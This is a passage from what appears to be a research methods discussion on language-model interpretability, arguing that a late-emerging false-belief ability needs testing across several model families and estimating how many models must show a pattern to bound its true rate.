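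This supports comparing signals by what they do and when they appear, more than by their exact location. But looking back one token is about the simplest operation a language model can learn, and the largest model in the study had 410 million parameters. Pythia models stayed near chance on false beliefs even at 12 billion parameters. An ability that appears late, and in only some models, may develop much less consistently than looking back one token does.

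The apple experiment should therefore cover several model families and, where they exist, several training runs of the same model. If a pattern appears in all three models tested, the true rate among similar models could be as low as 37% (the cube root of 0.05). If it appears in all ten of ten models, the lower limit rises to 74%. Both figures assume that the models are an independent random sample, but publicly available models are not, since many share training data and design.
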